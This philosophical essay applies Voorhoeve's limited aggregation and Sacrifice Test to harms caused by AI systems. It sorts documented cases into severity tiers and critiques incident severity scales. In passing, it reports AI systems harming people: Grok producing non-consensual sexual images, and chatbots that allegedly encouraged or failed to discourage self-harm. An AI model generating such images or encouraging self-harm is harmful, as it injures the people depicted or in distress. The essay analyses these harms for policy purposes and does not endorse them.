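People need not be impartial about their own lives, so Voorhoeve asks the decision-maker to imagine being each person in turn, caring as much about herself as morality allows and only as much about strangers as it requires. Suppose P will become paraplegic and a stranger has a terminal illness. Both conditions have natural causes, nobody else can help, and P can pay for only one treatment. It would be admirable of her to pay for the stranger's, but she may pay for her own. P and the stranger can then each put their own claim first, so the one-to-one comparisons end in disagreement, and adding up the claims is a reasonable way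 to settle it. If P faces only a headache, she must put the stranger first. Everyone, including the people with headaches, then agrees on whose claim has priority, so there is no disagreement to settle by adding up the claims.

Suppose a person may weigh her own loss at most *m* times as heavily as a stranger's equal loss. She may then put her own claim of strength *s* ahead of a stranger's claim of strength *S* only if *ms* ≥ *S*, so the relevance threshold *k* is 1/*m*. A threshold of 0.05, for example, means that she may weigh her own loss up to twenty times as heavily as a stranger's equal loss. Voorhoeve does not propose a single multiplier, and the permission to favor oneself may not follow such a simple rule.

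In his later version of the argument, a claim counts if and only if we could sympathize with its owner's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. He takes "sympathy" in Adam Smith's sense, which means imagining yourself in someone's place with morally proper attitudes, whatever that person actually feels. A user's claim to get his account back therefore doesn't become relevant just because he would happily let a stranger die for it. Paraplegia stays relevant even if a saint would give up her legs for a stranger.

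Under what we will call the Sacrifice Test, a harm is relevant to a greater one only if a person may refuse to suffer it to spare someone else the greater one. Voorhoeve thinks every harm that passes is relevant, but he notes in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (2018) that Kamm denies that even paraplegia is relevant when we could save a life instead. Someone could accept the Sacrifice Test and still agree with Kamm, because the test states only a necessary condition for relevance.

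### Five AI harms against a death

To apply the test to an AI harm, we imagine that a person could save a stranger's life by suffering that harm herself, and that nobody else could help. The verdicts below are judgments about the cases as described.

| Harm | May she refuse it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong search answer that wastes ten minutes | Clearly not | The answer leads to a serious injury |
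| A wrongly closed account, restored within a week | Clearly not | She earns her living through it |
| A lost job | Disputed | She soon finds another, or never does |
| A sexual deepfake that people she knows have seen | Disputed, probably yes | Hardly anyone sees it |
| Years in jail for someone else's crime | Clearly yes | The police release her the same day |

The first row concerns one person's loss, not a type of error. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about nail fungus, which is usually trivial but occasionally leads to a serious infection. The few people with serious infections have relevant claims even though the typical patient does not. Similarly, a search company cannot dismiss wrong answers as a class if a few of them injure someone badly.

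The lost job is a harder case. If a woman would be sacked for stopping to pull a drowning stranger out of a river, most people would probably say that she must rescue the stranger anyway. Yet few think she must give up her job to pay for a distant stranger's operation. Voorhoeve tentatively judges that nobody has to give up more than a few months of healthy life to save a young stranger, and plenty of people would rather lose those months than spend years out of work. The verdict depends partly on whether we picture an emergency in front of her or a death far away, although she loses the same job in both cases.

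A woman may well be entitled to refuse to be the subject of a deepfake even if someone dies as a result. But part of the reason may be that nobody has a right to use her likeness in this way, however much or little she would suffer. Her permission to refuse would then be a poor measure of her loss, and under ARC the strength of a claim depends on the loss. To use the test properly, we would have to imagine the same humiliation and fear without the violation, and it is not clear that anyone can. Jailing also violates a person's rights, but the lost years are enough to decide that case.

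### Whether the test begs the question

Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, accepts that one death outweighs one headache but denies that the headache therefore has no weight. If I may not put my headache ahead of a stranger's life, perhaps an impartial third party may not do so either, or treat the two claims as equal. But the third party could still give my headache a small weight in proportion to its size, as full aggregationists do. To rule this out, Voorhoeve would have to show that I may not give my own headache even proportional weight, for example by tossing a coin so biased that it almost always favours the stranger. Schönherr thinks the only reason to forbid the coin toss is that my headache is irrelevant, which is what Voorhoeve's test was supposed to explain.

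The coin is a difficulty. People drive to the chemist's for headache tablets knowing there is a very small chance they will kill a pedestrian, so tossing a sufficiently biased coin may not be wrong. Small chances of death need separate treatment.

Voorhoeve does not answer Schönherr in these papers, but he answers a related objection from John Halstead, that we fail to sympathize with the person with the headache only if we have already decided to compare claims one against one. Voorhoeve replies that he does assume one-to-one comparison has some merit, and uses the test to identify which departures from it are especially bad. He also appeals to reflective equilibrium, in which principles and confident judgments about cases support each other. This is a fair defence against the charge that he designed the theory to give the answers he wanted. It will not persuade a full aggregationist, who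 sees no merit in ignoring the numbers, but it gives someone drawn to both aggregation and one-to-one comparison a reason to stop adding up claims at one point rather than another.

Another defence offers no deeper justification. Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* describes Tadros's view that it is a basic moral fact that much stronger claims cancel weaker ones. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, distinguishes cancelling from outweighing. An outweighed reason keeps its weight, whereas a life at stake disables a headache as a reason in that choice. This would explain why the headache has zero weight, but anyone who doubts that it does will also doubt that it is disabled.

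Badano (2016), in *On the Moral Importance of Numbers, Relevance, and the Workings of Non-Aggregative Reasoning*, objects to an earlier step, in which Voorhoeve magnifies one person's claim at a time. Suppose each person may multiply their own claim by twenty. On the invented scale used above, someone facing weeks of detention can raise her claim from 100 to 2,000, which exceeds the 1,000 assigned to a death. But the dying person may also magnify his claim, to 20,000. If both magnified claims enter the same comparison, the dying person's claim is stronger from every point of view, and the view no longer allows any aggregation. Thomas Nagel, from whom Voorhoeve takes the method of comparing people in pairs, asked us to see things from everyone's position at once. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, remarks that we can imagine ourselves in only one person's position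 at a time, which is some reason to take the positions in sequence. Badano had already argued that we can't fully imagine even one other life, and that we should stay as close as we can to the ideal of seeing from every position at once.

### What a third party should do

Schönherr uses Parfit's reply to Taurek to argue against Voorhoeve. If an official can save either B's arm or C's life, B should realize that his special reasons for saving his own arm do not apply to the official.

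Voorhoeve can agree, because under ARC the official must save C. Here he differs from Taurek, who would let the official save the arm. For Voorhoeve, B's permission matters only when there are others like B, because it then determines whether the official may add their claims together. He must still explain why an official who is not permitted to share B's partiality should consider it at all. He answers that the official should weigh a claim B could decently press, but that a person who would have had to give way herself cannot complain when an official ignores her claim.

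The Sacrifice Test is safer as a necessary condition for counting a lesser harm against a greater one than as a sufficient condition. If I would have had to accept a headache to save somebody's life, I have little complaint when an official lets me have it. But even if I may refuse to lose my arm to save somebody's life, it doesn't follow that an official should count the loss of my arm towards outweighing that life. A defender of limited aggregation therefore needs a further argument for adding up the harms that pass the test.

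### A threshold without a sharp edge

Nobody can say exactly where permissible self-concern ends. Voorhoeve concedes this, and notes that Parfit thought such questions might have no precise answer. Suppose we can say only that *k* lies between 0.005 and 0.05. On the invented scale, a false content label (0.1) never counts against a death, weeks of detention (100) always count, and only the status of months of stopped benefits (20) remains open. A vague threshold still allows many definite verdicts, but it helps least with the middling harms that people actually disagree about.

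Vagueness also leaves a point somewhere in the region where a claim jumps from no weight to full weight. Mann reports a proposal by Alec Walen that removes the jump by letting a claim's weight fade gradually to zero as the gap widens. Suppose a death has strength 1,000, the threshold is 50, and the fraction of its strength that a claim keeps rises evenly from zero at 50 to one at 1,000. It would then take 191 claims of strength 100 to outweigh the death, 1,584 claims of strength 60, or 18,628 claims of strength 51. No number of claims at 50 would be enough. The required number rises steeply as claims get closer to 50 instead of jumping from 21 to infinity, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

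Dale Dorsey, looking for a more natural boundary, held that a harm that interferes with someone's major life projects is worse than any number of harms that do not. Schönherr replies with the example of Bob, whose life project is to become a trombonist. Noise-related headaches force Bob to settle for the flute, his second choice. It is hard to believe that sparing him this matters more than sparing a million people a month of serious migraines, even if none of them has to abandon a life project.

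### The Dutch proposal

In 2006 a Dutch advisory council proposed that public money should not pay for treating ailments that impose only a small burden on otherwise healthy people. Voorhoeve analyses the plan in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is the loss of one year of full health. The council set the threshold at 0.1 DALY per year of illness. Nail fungus fell below it, and erectile dysfunction just reached it. For ailments at or above the threshold, the state would pay, for each DALY averted, up to €80,000 multiplied by the ailment's annual burden.

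Saving a twenty-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty averts 60 DALYs, so the state would pay up to €4.8 million. Preventing ten years of erectile dysfunction averts one DALY and is worth up to €8,000, so preventing 600 such cases is worth as much as saving the life. Paraplegia has an annual burden of 0.3, so preventing sixty years of it averts 18 DALYs and is worth up to €432,000. Twelve cases of paraplegia would therefore outweigh the life, but no number of fungal nail infections would.

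Voorhoeve defends the plan's general form but not where it draws the line, because a person cares about her whole life rather than a single year. An ailment with a burden of 0.09 a year falls below the line, yet over sixty years it adds up to the loss of 5.4 years of health, and nobody is required to give up that much to save a stranger. He would set the line at or below a *lifetime* burden of 0.33 DALY, or about four months. If claims were proportional to healthy years lost, four months against sixty years would put *k* near 1/180, far below the 0.05 used in the worked examples. Giving extra weight to the worse off would lower *k* further.

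The Dutch government first rejected the council's recommendations, but a later coalition endorsed them in outline in 2012. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe the 0.1 line as part of the method that the national health-care institute now uses. John Broome points out that British hospitals, by contrast, routinely hand out painkillers for headaches, although the total money spent on them would cure a few people of severe illnesses. He says he has never heard anyone object. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients communicate and recover better, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a service that looks after them in small ways. If so, the painkillers may not take money away from saving lives.

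### What surveys show about the line

In 1990 officials in the US state of Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health scheme for the poor, by cost-effectiveness. Tooth capping came out above surgery for appendicitis, and public outrage led the state to abandon the ranking. The outrage could mean either that people thought the officials gave too little weight to saving a life, or that they thought no number of capped teeth could outweigh a life saved.

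Voorhoeve reviewed four earlier studies to separate these possibilities. He later ran a survey with Luptakova, designed to avoid some of those studies' faults. The table gives the share of answers that fit limited aggregation in this survey and in three of the earlier studies.

| People asked | Grave harm | Small harm | Middling harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 US students, 1996 | Ten deaths | A cyst on the hand | A benign tumour causing severe headaches | 35.7% |
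| 827 people chosen to represent the US, 2007 | Ten cases of quadriplegia | Paralysis of one foot | Paraplegia | 19.5% |
| 642 British and Norwegian students, 2015 | One person's poverty | A loss of £1 to each rich person | None | 33.0% |
| 389 people chosen to represent the UK, 2023 | 100 deaths | A nail disease | Paraplegia | 33% |

Voorhoeve inferred the first two figures from published totals. The 1996 researchers asked how many cures would equal the *benefit* of saving ten lives, so they may have missed people who think we should save the lives even when the cures would do more good. The 2007 figure is probably too low as well, because a paralysed foot is hardly a minor harm. In the income study, respondents favoured a large enough gain for one poor person over a £1 loss to any number of rich people, but rejected absolute priority for the worst off. Some may have thought that losing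 £1 does not make a rich person worse off. In the fourth earlier study, of 83 Spanish students, most would save ten newborns rather than treat moderate pain in a very large number of people, but would treat severe ailments instead if enough people had them. The published results include only median answers, so they don't show how many individuals held both views.

In the UK survey, 71 per cent said that no number of nail cases could take priority over the deaths, and 13 per cent said the same of paraplegia. But 44 per cent gave answers that didn't fit full, limited or no aggregation, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing equal numbers of people with conditions they had rated as clearly unequal in severity. The 33 per cent falls to 25 per cent if one excludes everyone who gave equal numbers equal priority, including those who saw little difference in severity between paraplegia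 and the fatal disease.

These results suggest that many people draw a line somewhere between a cyst and a tumour that causes debilitating headaches. The gap between those harms is wide, and a lost job could fall on either side of the line. None of the studies covered jail or sexual humiliation, so they cannot settle the disputed AI cases. A better survey would present the same people with a long series of harms and let them discuss their answers.

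People may also refuse to let small harms add up because they stop registering increases in large numbers, as if the total value of curing cysts had a ceiling below the value of saving ten lives. If so, they are making a mistake about numbers. Voorhoeve doubts this explanation, since research suggests that our untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm has no ceiling. He proposed testing his own explanation by asking people which benefits they would be permitted to keep for themselves rather than save a stranger, and comparing their answers with the harms they were willing to add up.

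Kneer and Viehoff made that comparison as part of three experiments with 383 people in total, and found no significant correlation. The result weakens Voorhoeve's suggestion that concern about permissible sacrifice explains the popular verdict on headaches and deaths. It does not refute the Sacrifice Test as a moral principle, since people may apply their own principles inconsistently and a modest sample can miss a real correlation. It also means that a company could not learn which harms its users would add up against a death by asking which sacrifices they would feel free to refuse.

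## How serious documented AI harms are for the person harmed

To apply the Sacrifice Test to an AI harm, we need to know how much one person loses by it. Each seriousness tier therefore groups harms that are about equally grave for the person who suffers them, however many people do. Labels such as "wrongful arrest" and "content removal" identify the error but not the size of the loss, since a wrongful arrest can mean an evening at a police station or months in jail.

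### What makes a harm serious for one person

The strength of a person's claim depends on the size of her loss as well as on how badly off she would otherwise be. Duration and reversibility help determine the size of the loss. An hour without access to a bank account is a nuisance, but three months without it can lead to eviction. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) treats both as attributes that change how ethically serious a harm is. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal for mandatory incident reports, lists duration and "remediability" among the facts that a report should record. A harm is remediable in this sense if the people affected can again be at least as well off as they were before it.

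Refunds often don't fully repair the harm. If an agency takes a woman's wages by mistake and repays them two years later, she has her money back but not the flat she lost in the meantime. Her loss includes what she went through before the refund and whatever the refund did not repair.

Scoring each factor separately can count the same loss twice. A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one largely because it lasts longer, so adding points for both duration and irreversibility may count the same years twice. It is safer to describe how the person's life goes with and without the harm, and to use the factors as a checklist.

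It is harder to account for whether a harm violates a right. Suppose two women each lose two days, one in a police cell after a false face match and the other at an airport closed by snow. The detention will usually be worse because of the fear, humiliation and arrest record, which all count toward the size of the woman's loss. But even if the two losses were equal, only the detained woman could complain that somebody had wronged her. That complaint matters for blame and compensation, and perhaps for what the police owe her, but under ARC the strength of a claim depends on the loss. I would therefore record the violation separately and not let it raise the harm's tier. Otherwise a leaked e-mail address would count as grave simply because privacy is a right.

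A harm's severity tier must not depend on the number of victims. Under ARC, that number matters only later, when adding up the relevant claims. If an official rated false content labels "severe" because a hundred million people received one, and then treated every severe harm as relevant to a death, the labels would wrongly count against a death. It would also be a mistake to rate a death as less serious because only one person died, since she loses as much as she would have lost in a disaster that killed thousands.

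### Documented cases in four tiers

The four harms on the invented scale fall into different tiers: trivial (a false label), moderate (months of stopped benefits), grave (weeks of detention), and fatal (a death). Real cases fit these tiers less neatly, and there is often little evidence about what happened to each person.

Errors in AI answers about the news are the best-measured of the minor harms. For an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. The assistants dated from the first half of 2025, so these rates may be out of date. The study measured faults in answers, not harm to readers. Most people who read a wrong answer probably lose a few minutes or believe something false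 about a politician for a while, but that is a guess.

Mistaken content removals are usually minor too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Someone whose holiday photo disappears for a day loses very little, but a shopkeeper who sells only through Instagram can lose a month's income if Meta suspends her account.

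False fraud findings tend to do more than minor harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, often with no human check. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of its automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. It had demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum, and collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. The people it accused had recently been out of work, so many had little money to spare. The harm was probably moderate for those who got their money back within months, but others went bankrupt.

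The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed people more severely. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, about 26,000 by an early official estimate, and demanded that they repay entire allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families spent years in debt and lost their homes. For part of that time, a risk-scoring algorithm helped select which applications officials examined. The algorithm was only one cause, because officials and the courts also applied a rule under which a small paperwork error could cost a family the whole allowance.

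The seriousness of sexual deepfakes is harder to judge, because researchers can count images more easily than they can find out what happened to the people in them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of an episode in early 2026. Some women may appear in many of those images, while others may never learn that they appear in one. If classmates or colleagues pass an image around, the victim may leave her school or job, and she can never be sure that every copy is gone.

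Most claims that a chatbot caused a death are still allegations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe news reports from 2024 to 2026 of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in some cases over thousands of messages. Their families' lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to the victims' mental health problems. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these suits, so the allegations in them were not tested in court. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued it in 2025. The doubt about causation affects whether these deaths belong in a table of AI harms, but not which severity tier they would fall in.

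Other deaths have a clearer link to an AI system. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US crash investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also blamed the safety driver, who was watching her phone.

| Tier | What one person loses | Documented cases | Figures, which do not affect the tier |
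|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Minutes or hours, or an annoyance she soon forgets | A wrong answer about the news; a post that the platform soon restores | Significant faults in 45% of news answers; 10–20% of Meta's removals possibly mistaken |
| Moderate | Weeks or months of hardship or distress, with a good chance of recovery | A false fraud finding and a later refund; a night or two in custody; a sexual deepfake that few people see | 93% of 22,427 automated findings in Michigan wrong; 6,700 Grok images an hour at the peak, of unknown effect |
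| Grave | Months of freedom, a home, or years of health or security | Dutch families ruined by debt; five months in jail after a false face match; a sexual deepfake that drives its victim from school or work | About 26,000 Dutch parents on an early estimate, not all gravely harmed |
| Fatal | Her life | The pedestrian in Arizona; suicides that lawsuits attribute to chatbots (alleged) | No reliable count |

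The boundaries between tiers are judgments, and someone else could reasonably move a case up or down by one tier. The tiers are also not relevance thresholds, since whether a moderate harm counts against a fatal one depends on *k*. Two harms in the grave tier can differ a good deal in strength. Ten years in jail, for example, would be far worse than five months. Tiers give a ranking, which may be enough to exclude the trivial harms when a life is at stake. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) also bases its measure of AI harm on ranked severity, so that nobody has to supply exact numbers. But ARC's last step adds strengths together, and we cannot work out from a ranking alone how many ruined families it takes to outweigh a death.

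### One error in several tiers

The consequences of a false face match vary widely in severity. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. A year earlier, police in New Jersey had arrested Nijeer Parks after another false match, and he spent about ten days in jail. In March 2026 the broadcaster WDAY reported the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, had linked to bank fraud with the help of facial recognition. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. By her account, she could not pay her bills from jail and lost her home.

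The software made much the same mistake about all three, but people responded differently, including in how long they took to check an alibi. There must also be false matches that do almost no harm and go unreported, because an officer looks at the photo, sees a different person and moves on.

The harm from content moderation errors also varies widely in severity. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse. The company closed his account, and he lost his e-mail, his phone number and years of family photos. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported in 2022. If the same software had flagged a picture in an account he rarely used, he might not have noticed.

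Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) point out in *ECHO* that similar biases have very different consequences in medical diagnosis and in news recommendation. The cases above suggest that even knowing the setting isn't enough to judge severity, because the harm also depends on the victim's savings, her lawyer and how quickly somebody corrects the mistake. A company using tiers therefore cannot assign a single tier to all "false positives" or all "moderation errors". It has to estimate how many of the people affected fall into each tier, and the harm to a small share in the grave tier can matter more than the harm to everyone else combined.

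### Where severity scales mix gravity with numbers

Several organisations rate the severity of AI incidents, and most of their scales combine how badly each victim is harmed with the number of victims.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, begins with the individual and ends with the crowd. In its definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident becomes serious if one person dies or suffers serious harm to her health. It becomes a disaster if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed that community's capacity to cope. The step from incident to serious incident can therefore turn on one person's loss, whereas the step to disaster depends on how widely the harm spreads. (Legal definitions of a serious incident raise further problems.)

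An older scale from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a single rating for how bad the harm was, how many people suffered it and whether it happened at all. CSET analysts used the scale to annotate the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database's *CSETv0* page defines harm as "severe" if a small number of people are gravely injured or killed and "critical" if many people are killed. Both levels also include events in which this almost happened, so a car that nearly hits a cyclist can receive the same rating as one that kills her.

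The most widely used scale has five levels and comes from work by CSET and the researcher Simon Mylius. The research group MIT FutureTech published a version with ten types of harm for a survey in which experts forecast the severity of AI risks. The table shows parts of three of that version's columns.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
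| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |

On this scale, a leak of identifiable data about 1,000,001 people ranks above an accident that kills 99. A leak affecting slightly fewer people ranks equal to the accident. The financial column can also understate serious harm to one person. If an unemployed man loses $9,000 because of a false fraud finding, his loss counts as negligible, although he may lose his home as a result. If a thousand people each lose $9,000 this way, the $9 million total counts as substantial, although each person's loss is the same as his. The column does not account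 for how poor the victims are.

The scale is still reasonable for its purpose. The experts were forecasting the total damage that each kind of risk might do to society over five years, so the number of victims matters. A full aggregationist would also want a total, although not one that puts a data leak above 99 deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues, who ran the survey, acknowledge in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the same level may not represent equally severe harm in different columns. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which has the same rating as more than a million deaths, might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. Such ratings become a problem for limited aggregation when someone uses them to decide which harms are serious enough to count.

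Gomez and colleagues tested a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. They suggest that a single Grok deepfake might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but that millions of them together reach 4 or 5. The number of images is a good reason for regulators in several countries to act. But it does not make the harm to any one woman more serious, so it cannot make an irrelevant claim relevant.

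They also found that the deepfakes scored only 3 in each category when they applied the scale's written descriptions strictly. The incident reached level 3 in several categories at once, but the scale had no way to combine them. Limited aggregation allows losses to be combined within one life. If a deepfake costs a woman her job, her sleep and her friends, her claim should reflect all of those losses together. A scale should therefore combine each victim's losses while keeping different victims' claims separate, rather than the reverse.

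### Recording the two separately

Medicine has long had a scale that rates how badly a patient is harmed, without counting how many patients are harmed. The World Health Organization classifies harm to a patient as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study, clinicians used these classes to rate the harm that bad medical recommendations could do. A harm is moderate if, for instance, it prolongs a hospital stay or calls for an extra procedure. It is severe if the patient needs life-saving treatment, has a shorter life expectancy or suffers major permanent harm. A recommendation that could kill one patient therefore gets the same rating as one that could kill a thousand.

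AI incident reports could do the same with little extra work. Dixon and Frase already separate the "level of severity", meaning how acutely the harm affects people, from the size of the population exposed, although they don't build a metric. The OECD's reporting framework, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, has 29 criteria, with separate fields for severity and the number of people affected. But only seven criteria are mandatory, including severity but not the number affected. The top level of the severity field is also still "disaster", so that field captures some of the information about numbers.

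The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies a descendant of the five-level scale to the AI Incident Database, also records how many people were harmed. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the tracker's data, each incident has separate fields for the number of people and 30 severity ratings, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories. Dividing a rating by the number of victims does not give the gravity of each person's harm. If a data leak is rated level 4 because it affected more than a million people, the rating doesn't show what happened to any of them.

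A better record would give the number of people in each tier. Imagine a leak of 1.2 million home addresses. Almost all the victims get only junk mail, 1,000 spend months dealing with identity theft, and eight have to move house because violent former partners have found them. On the MIT scale, the privacy harm would be level 4. The tier record would list 1,198,992 trivial harms, 1,000 moderate ones, eight grave ones and no deaths.

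Suppose the company can prevent either the leak or a separate fault that will kill one person. On the invented scale, each grave harm has a strength of 100 and each moderate harm 20. With *k* at 0.05, only the eight grave harms count against the death. Their total is 800, against 1,000 for the death, so the company should prevent the death. With the much lower threshold of 1/180 that Voorhoeve's lifetime limit suggested, the identity thefts also count and add 20,000, so the company should prevent the leak. The junk mail is irrelevant on either threshold, although it accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the victims and for the level 4 rating.

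### Harms to dignity and harms that nobody notices

Some harms are hard to rate for severity because the victim loses nothing easily measured. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. Few people would call the harm trivial, though the label cost them no money and took up hardly any of their time, and Google apologised. Tantalaki and colleagues use a taxonomy that puts such cases in their own class, representational harms, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological distress and violations of dignity did not fit any of the severity descriptions they worked with. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since added a category for psychological harm, according to its *Harm Taxonomy* page.

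A separate category helps people notice these harms, but we still have to judge how serious they are. We can ask how long the person's distress lasted, whether she avoids places or people because of it, and whether others now treat her with less respect. One insulting label may do little lasting damage to someone secure in her job and friendships, whereas a sexual image of a student that her whole school has seen may change years of her life. The gorilla label may be degrading even if its target laughed it off, and these questions would miss that. That wrong lies in how he was treated, so it belongs with the violation of rights noted beside the tier. The label may also harm Black people as a group, which no single person's tier can include.

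Some harms can be serious even if the victim never discovers them. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects a woman for a job she would otherwise have got. She may blame bad luck, but she still loses the salary, and not knowing about the error makes things worse because she cannot appeal. The harm should be placed in the same tier as if she had known about it, leaving out the distress of knowing.

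A deepfake that its subject never hears about is different, because the rest of her life may go on unchanged. Philosophers who think that only experiences make a life go better or worse must say that she has lost nothing. Those who think a life can go worse through events the person never learns of, such as a friend's secret betrayal, can say that she has lost something important. ARC ties claims to well-being without deciding between these views, so the strength of her claim under ARC depends on which view is right. I am inclined to treat an undiscovered deepfake as a harm, but a less serious one than a deepfake her acquaintances have seen, since she escapes the fear and the gossip. If strangers are sharing it, she also runs a continuing risk that someone she knows will find it.

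### What the incident databases miss

All these placements rest on cases that somebody reported. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news stories contain only a fraction of AI harms, with too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow or spread thinly. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?* page, and depends on voluntary submissions. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it also misses harms that build up over many events.

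The databases include minor incidents as well as disasters. CSET's analysts rated about a hundred incidents on their older scale, judging 46 negligible and only six severe. But a negligible incident usually gets into a database because it was funny, embarrassing or about a famous company, while ordinary wrong answers go unrecorded.

The number of incident records does not show how many people were affected. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 described one person each, while the twelve from 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, but the total is so high because others drew on safety tests or on broad statements, such as OpenAI's estimate of how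 many users showed signs of distress. These figures count conversations, not deaths, and nobody knows what happened to most of the people involved.

Under limited aggregation, missing records hardly matter when the choice is between a death and wrong answers about the news, because the wrong answers are irrelevant however many there were. But unreported moderate and grave harms can change the verdict. If a hundred people lost their benefits because of a faulty model and the records include only the three who spoke to a journalist, an official who compares them with a wrongful detention may help the wrong group. On the invented scale, six people who lost benefits are enough to outweigh one detention, so learning of three more would reverse her verdict.

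## Small algorithmic harms that build up in one life

Databases that record AI failures one incident at a time can miss a person who suffers many small ones. If an automated system wrongly rejects a woman's job application, she loses an interview. If similar systems reject her every week for a year, she may run through her savings and lose her home. That would be a cumulative harm, in which many small losses add up to a serious one for the same person. Defenders of limited aggregation refuse to add up a million people's headaches, so they need to explain why they may add up her rejections.

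### Adding up one person's losses

When many small losses all fall on one woman, she suffers their total, even if, like Parfit's patient with fifty headaches, she never feels it all at once. The objection to adding up different people's headaches was that nobody suffers the total, so the separateness of persons gives no reason against adding her losses together.

Under the Sacrifice Test, wasting ten minutes on a wrong search answer clearly did not count against a death. But someone who wastes ten minutes every day for forty years loses about 2,400 hours, or roughly 100 days. That is not far short of the four months of healthy life at which Voorhoeve would set the threshold, although wasting an hour is not as bad as losing an hour of life.

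Her gains count too. If the same software saves her half an hour a day, she is better off with it than without it, and her only complaint is that it could be better. Saving a colleague half an hour would not make up for her loss in the same way.

Adding up small harms often gives the wrong total. A woman rejected by ten employers has not lost ten jobs, because she could have taken only one. But the harm of ten rejections can also be far more than ten times the harm of one. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, point out that the difference between no acceptances and one is usually much greater than the difference between one and two. We should judge the strength of her claim by comparing her life with and without the whole series of rejections.

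### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether acts that each make no noticeable difference can still be seriously wrong. He first imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom puts one victim in agony by turning up the current on a machine. In a second version, each torturer turns up the current on all thousand machines, but by an amount too small for any victim to notice. Once all the torturers have done this, every victim is in the same agony as in the first version. No torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off, but Parfit thinks they act just as wrongly as the torturers in the first version.

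To excuse small algorithmic harms, we would have to assume that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong. Parfit calls this a mistake in moral mathematics. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment takes better account of such effects than Parfit's approach does.

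The case is especially awkward for limited aggregation. Suppose that each step also cures one bystander's migraine. Give a day of agony a strength of 100 and a migraine a strength of 4, and keep *k* at 0.05. One step harms each victim by a thousandth of the agony, or 0.1, which is below the migraine's threshold of 0.2. Under ARC, the harms to all thousand victims therefore don't count, and the step should be taken. The same is true of every later step, so by the end a thousand people have been spared a migraine and a thousand others are in agony. If we treat the thousand steps as one choice, ARC forbids them, because a migraine is too weak to count against a day of agony. A full aggregationist would have refused the first step, since a thousand harms of 0.1 add up to 100.

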